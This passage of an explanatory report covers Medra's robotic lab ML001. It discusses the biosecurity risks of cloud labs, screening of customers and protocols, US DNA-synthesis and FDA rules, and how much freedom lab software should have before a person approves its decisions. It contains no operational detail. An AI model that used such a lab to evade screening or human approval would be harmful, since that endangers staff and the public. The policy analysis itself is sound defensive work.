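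Overall success rates for AI-discovered drugs are encouraging only in Phase 1. IntuitionLabs cites a 2024 analysis by the consultancy BCG in which at least 80 per cent of AI-discovered molecules passed Phase 1, compared with 60 per cent of all drugs in Sertkaya and colleagues' figures. If success rates in later phases stayed the same, about 17 in every 100 AI-discovered drugs entering trials would win approval, rather than 12 or 13. But Bilodeau reports that the advantage may not last into later trials. That would make sense if AI is good at designing safe, drug-like molecules, which is usually enough to pass Phase 1, but is not yet good at choosing targets.

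Medra's effect on success rates will take years to measure. At the average pace, a candidate that began its nonclinical stage when ML001 opened in April 2026 would finish Phase 2 in early 2033 and win approval in early 2036. Even if Medra halved the nonclinical stage, the candidate wouldn't finish Phase 2 until late 2031.

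## What are the risks, and who oversees a robotic biology lab?

The most serious risk is that someone could use a robotic laboratory for dangerous work. In a June 2026 NPR story carried by Michigan Public, Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy warned that AI could let people with little or no scientific training run experiments with questionable goals. He said the difficulty of controlling biology has so far given the public some natural protection.

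*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews the evidence on how much AI helps untrained people. In a randomised trial of 153 people, language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks, though they helped a little with intermediate steps. Another study found that, on tasks that need only a computer, novices with a language model were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The difference suggests that hands-on skill is still a barrier, although some researchers think the barrier is lower than such trials imply.

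A robotic laboratory could lower it further by doing the hands-on work. But ML001's customers don't control the robots directly, and Medra can refuse a job. According to Softnews, companies that run laboratories for remote customers say that they review planned experiments and that complete digital records make monitoring easier. Medra already has such records, because its robots log every motion.

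However, logs mostly help investigators after an experiment has finished, and they record how a robotic arm moved a liquid but not what the liquid contained. A laboratory therefore also needs to know who its customers are. Knowing its customers doesn't protect it from its own staff, and Chan and colleagues warn that staff can bypass the usual checks.

The present danger may be small because few such laboratories exist. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that exaggerating the risk could alienate people whose help is needed on biosecurity. It quotes a 2024 federal definition of a cloud lab as a highly automated laboratory that has diverse capabilities and that people can operate remotely by specifying protocols through software. ML001 seems to fit that definition, but only five customers had experiments scheduled when it opened.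 Medra can get to know five customers personally, but that will be much harder if it attracts enough to keep a hundred robotic arms busy day and night.

### How could a laboratory check customers and experiments?

*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the research organisation RAND suggested identity checks on customers and a security consortium of cloud laboratories. RAND modelled the consortium on one that DNA suppliers set up to regulate themselves. Shared standards would make it harder for a customer rejected by one laboratory to find another with weaker checks.

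In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose three tiers of customer checks for biological AI tools, inspired by banks' anti-money-laundering rules. They argue that filtering requests by keyword or content works poorly in biology because nobody can reliably predict what a new molecule will do. A laboratory that checked only the sequences customers sent would have the same problem.

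A laboratory can also examine the whole protocol, because reviews of single steps or reagents can miss an experiment's purpose. *Biosafety Cloud Lab Compliance Screener* (Gault, 2026) describes a prototype, built at a hackathon, that combines the steps into one workflow and checks it against a set of rules. It accepts JSON, the file format Medra's software uses to simulate experiments, so Medra could probably add a similar check before each run. The prototype is only a proof of concept, though, and a person would still have to judge unclear cases.

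Screening can conflict with confidentiality. Medra's customers own their sequences and targets, and some may not want anyone else to examine them. An independent screening company could help by checking a sequence and giving Medra only the verdict.

In its June 2026 announcement, Medra promised experiments with "minimal human intervention" but didn't mention screening customers or experiments. It may well screen both, since companies don't usually put security procedures in a product announcement. Medra could still publish its basic policy, such as which organisms it won't handle and who reviews unusual requests, without helping anyone evade it.

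### Which rules apply to ML001?

Biosafety rules aim to prevent accidental exposure or release, while biosecurity rules aim to prevent deliberate misuse. Much of the US system consists of guidelines from federal agencies, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the government's audit office, but some rules legally bind private companies. Any laboratory must register with the government before it holds a pathogen or toxin on the federal select agent list, and employers must protect their staff from infectious material. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) has detailed guidelines for genetic engineering, but they bind only institutions that receive NIH money for such work and others that agree to follow them. The same rules apply whether a person or a robot handles the sample.

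In July 2026, the White House stopped federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous, as Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports. The policy generally does not cover purely computational research, but it applies once a proposal includes plans to create or modify such an agent. It also creates a group of federal agencies to monitor how AI is changing biology.

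Rules on synthetic DNA are more specific. Laboratories can order DNA by sending a sequence to a supplier, so the order is a natural place for a check. The government first issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). It later made screening a condition of federal funding, but a 2025 executive order left that requirement's future uncertain.

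On 5 November 2026, the White House replaced the earlier framework with a stricter policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from a non-profit security organisation, explains that recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must:

- Send every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA, to a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified.
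- Verify the customer's identity.
- Report flagged orders to the authorities.
- Keep records for at least eight years.

The policy also covers benchtop machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. A new machine must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The full requirements take effect in October 2027. An institution that breaks them could lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* notes that the earlier system relied mainly on suppliers to vouch for themselves.

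The policy will probably apply to Medra because DARPA is funding one of its projects. It won't apply to a drug company that uses only private money, even if the company has its DNA delivered to ML001. It also covers purchases of DNA, not experiments, and Medra wouldn't have to order any DNA to test a finished protein or living cells sent by a customer.

Neither NTI nor CITI Program describes a duty for laboratories to screen the experiments they run for remote customers. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues wrote in July that screening was still largely voluntary at the point where a digital design becomes a physical experiment. The November policy changes that for some DNA orders, but Medra still seems to have wide discretion over whose experiments it accepts.

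Work for customers abroad is subject to export controls, which can cover technical information as well as goods. Medra might need a licence to send certain results to another country. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2025) warns that cloud laboratories could become targets for illicit procurement and technology theft, and that awareness of these risks varies widely among them.

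### When does the FDA become involved?

The FDA has little direct oversight of early discovery because it regulates medical products, not biology laboratories in general. Most antibodies that ML001 tests will never reach a patient. The agency becomes directly involved when a developer asks to test a candidate in people and must show that the trial would be reasonably safe.

The FDA's Good Laboratory Practice rules, Part 58 of its regulations, apply to laboratory safety studies that support such an application. They cover tests on animals and cells, but not basic exploratory work on whether a substance might be useful or what its physical and chemical characteristics are. A binding assay on a new antibody would normally count as exploratory. A study of whether the final candidate damages the liver would fall under the rules if the developer planned to submit the results to the FDA.

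This division makes some sense. A mistake in early discovery can waste years and a lot of money, but a drug candidate still has to pass safety studies under stricter rules before anyone takes it. Those rules protect patients, but they don't stop someone from misusing a laboratory.

ML001 would have to work differently if it took on these safety studies. Each study needs a director, who is a named scientist with overall responsibility, and an independent quality assurance unit to monitor the work. The director must sign and date every change to the approved protocol and record the reason, so software could not revise the protocol and start the next run on its own unless the approved protocol already allowed for that change. FDA inspectors could also ask to see the laboratory and its records, and Medra's detailed logs would be an advantage in such an inspection.

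### Which decisions can the software make alone?

Medra's option to let the software change a protocol without approval is reasonable if a mistake would waste only the customer's time and samples. But customers shouldn't be able to waive approval if a mistake could harm Medra's staff or the public.

Ferreira da Silva and colleagues suggest matching the software's freedom to the cost, risk and reversibility of each action, and giving it more freedom only as evidence of its reliability builds up. The table illustrates how this principle could apply to the kind of work ML001 does, and is not Medra's policy.

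| Decision | Possible harm | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat an unclear reading | A few wasted wells | Software decides alone |
| Change a mixing time | A wasted plate | Software decides within limits set by a scientist |
| Use the last of a rare sample | A loss that nobody can reverse | Customer approves |
| Work with a new organism | Danger to staff or the public | Biosafety specialist approves before the run |
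| Report that an antibody works | Months of work on a false lead | Scientist checks the controls and failed attempts |

Companies tend to use AI agents more cautiously than Medra seems to plan to. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which most agents in commercial use took only a few steps before a person intervened. Models have improved much since then, but software that runs a laboratory overnight needs to take many more steps without intervention.

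Approval also works only if the reviewer has time to think. If the software on each of 100 arms sent one approval request an hour, a single reviewer would have 36 seconds to review each one and would probably start approving changes without reading them. Medra could avoid this by letting the software make minor changes without approval, which would leave people more time for the few changes that could do serious harm.

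*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that laboratories need separate controls for equipment safety and for misuse. A sensor that stops an arm from hitting someone can't stop the software from giving a customer dangerous information. To control misuse, the paper recommends recording which requests are allowed, when a person must review them, which models and databases the software can use, and who is accountable.

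AI developers also provide some protection. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic restricts access to protein design and some other biology functions in its most capable model. Medra can't rely entirely on such limits, because its platform can use models from several developers, whose restrictions may differ.

### Who answers for a harmful or wrong experiment?

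Software can't be sued or fined, so responsibility falls on people and companies. It could fall on the customer who set the goal, on Medra for running the experiment, or perhaps on the developer of the model that planned it. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues say that accountability becomes diffuse when agents work across institutions, and list liability among unresolved questions.

A contract can settle some questions of responsibility in advance. The customer could take responsibility for describing its samples honestly, and Medra for running the protocol safely and accurately. Responsibility for changes made by the software is harder to assign. If a customer turned off approval for those changes and the software then ruined a sample, Medra could argue that the customer had accepted the risk, and the customer that Medra had supplied faulty software. A contract can't remove either company's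 duties to people outside it, such as a neighbour harmed by an accidental release.

Wrong results raise a similar problem, as the corrected *Nature* paper from A-Lab shows. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues say that many of the paper's supposedly new compounds were versions of known materials, and that one had been in the software's training data. These errors could occur without any fault in the robots. The researchers had treated the system's output as discoveries without enough independent checking, and they had to correct the paper themselves. A drug developer would be in the same position if it announced a false positive from a repeatedly revised protocol.

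### How does the work change for scientists and technicians?

Reshma Shetty, a co-founder of Ginkgo, told NPR that she used to rush the design of her experiments because she also had to set them up and do all the pipetting. Now she spends more time on the design, and robots run the experiments overnight. People at A-Lab have made a similar change. Sisson describes them as architects who refine the machines, set the direction of research and decide what to test next.

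More time for design should lead to better experiments, but not necessarily more original ones. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues cite a large study which found that researchers who use AI publish more and receive more citations, while the range of topics studied has narrowed. They want training to include the judgement to resist this narrowing, as well as the technical skills to use autonomous laboratories.

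It is much less clear what will happen to technicians. NPR reports that Ginkgo's founders set out to replace human laboratory workers with robots. Shetty and her co-founder Jason Kelly say people are still needed to provide the right questions and limits, but scientists mostly do that work. Neither NPR's report on Ginkgo nor Sisson's on A-Lab gives figures for technicians' jobs.

The effect on technicians' hours will depend partly on how many more experiments laboratories run. If robots took over 60 per cent of the technicians' work on each experiment, a laboratory running the same number of experiments would need 60 per cent fewer technician hours. If it ran two and a half times as many, it would need the same number of hours as before, though more of them would go on loading supplies and dealing with equipment faults.

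Fewer people may also learn to do experiments by hand. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues worry that too much reliance on automation could produce scientists who can't evaluate its results. That would be especially bad for Medra, whose robots need experienced people to teach them unwritten techniques and to notice when a result looks wrong.

### Are the existing rules enough?

Some specialists doubt that more regulation would help. In *Written comments for Artificial Intelligence and Automated Laboratories for Biotechnology*, Carlson argued in 2024 that no data show that regulating widely available technologies such as DNA synthesis improves security. He thinks restrictions encourage piracy and can make people less safe. Another reason for caution is that there are few cloud laboratories, so rules written now might fit the industry badly in a few years.

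Others think the current rules leave obvious gaps. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) argues that the US system is structurally unable to detect and respond to certain kinds of threat. In June 2026, scientists, technology leaders and former officials signed an open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Nextgov.

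The November policy met some of these demands. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to carry it out. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the policy but criticised its 50-nucleotide threshold and its restriction to federally funded researchers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that it applies only in the United States and doesn't cover benchtop machines already in use. She also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in a pandemic whatever its cause.

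American rules could still have some effect abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to the American market. She also finds that the industry supports making screening a legal requirement. One reason is that suppliers that pay for careful checks can lose business to those that skip them.

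Remote laboratories could face the same pressure, because a rival that didn't vet new customers could charge less and start sooner. The cost of vetting would matter most for small, one-off jobs, since a large customer such as Genentech would send many batches after one check.

Congress is considering a broader law on DNA orders. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* in January, and the House has a related bill. Both will lapse in early January 2027 if they haven't passed. NTI wants Congress to combine them and cover every supplier, whether or not the buyer receives federal money. Its proposal concerns DNA suppliers and makers of benchtop machines, so Medra would still decide for itself how closely to examine the experiments that customers send to ML001.
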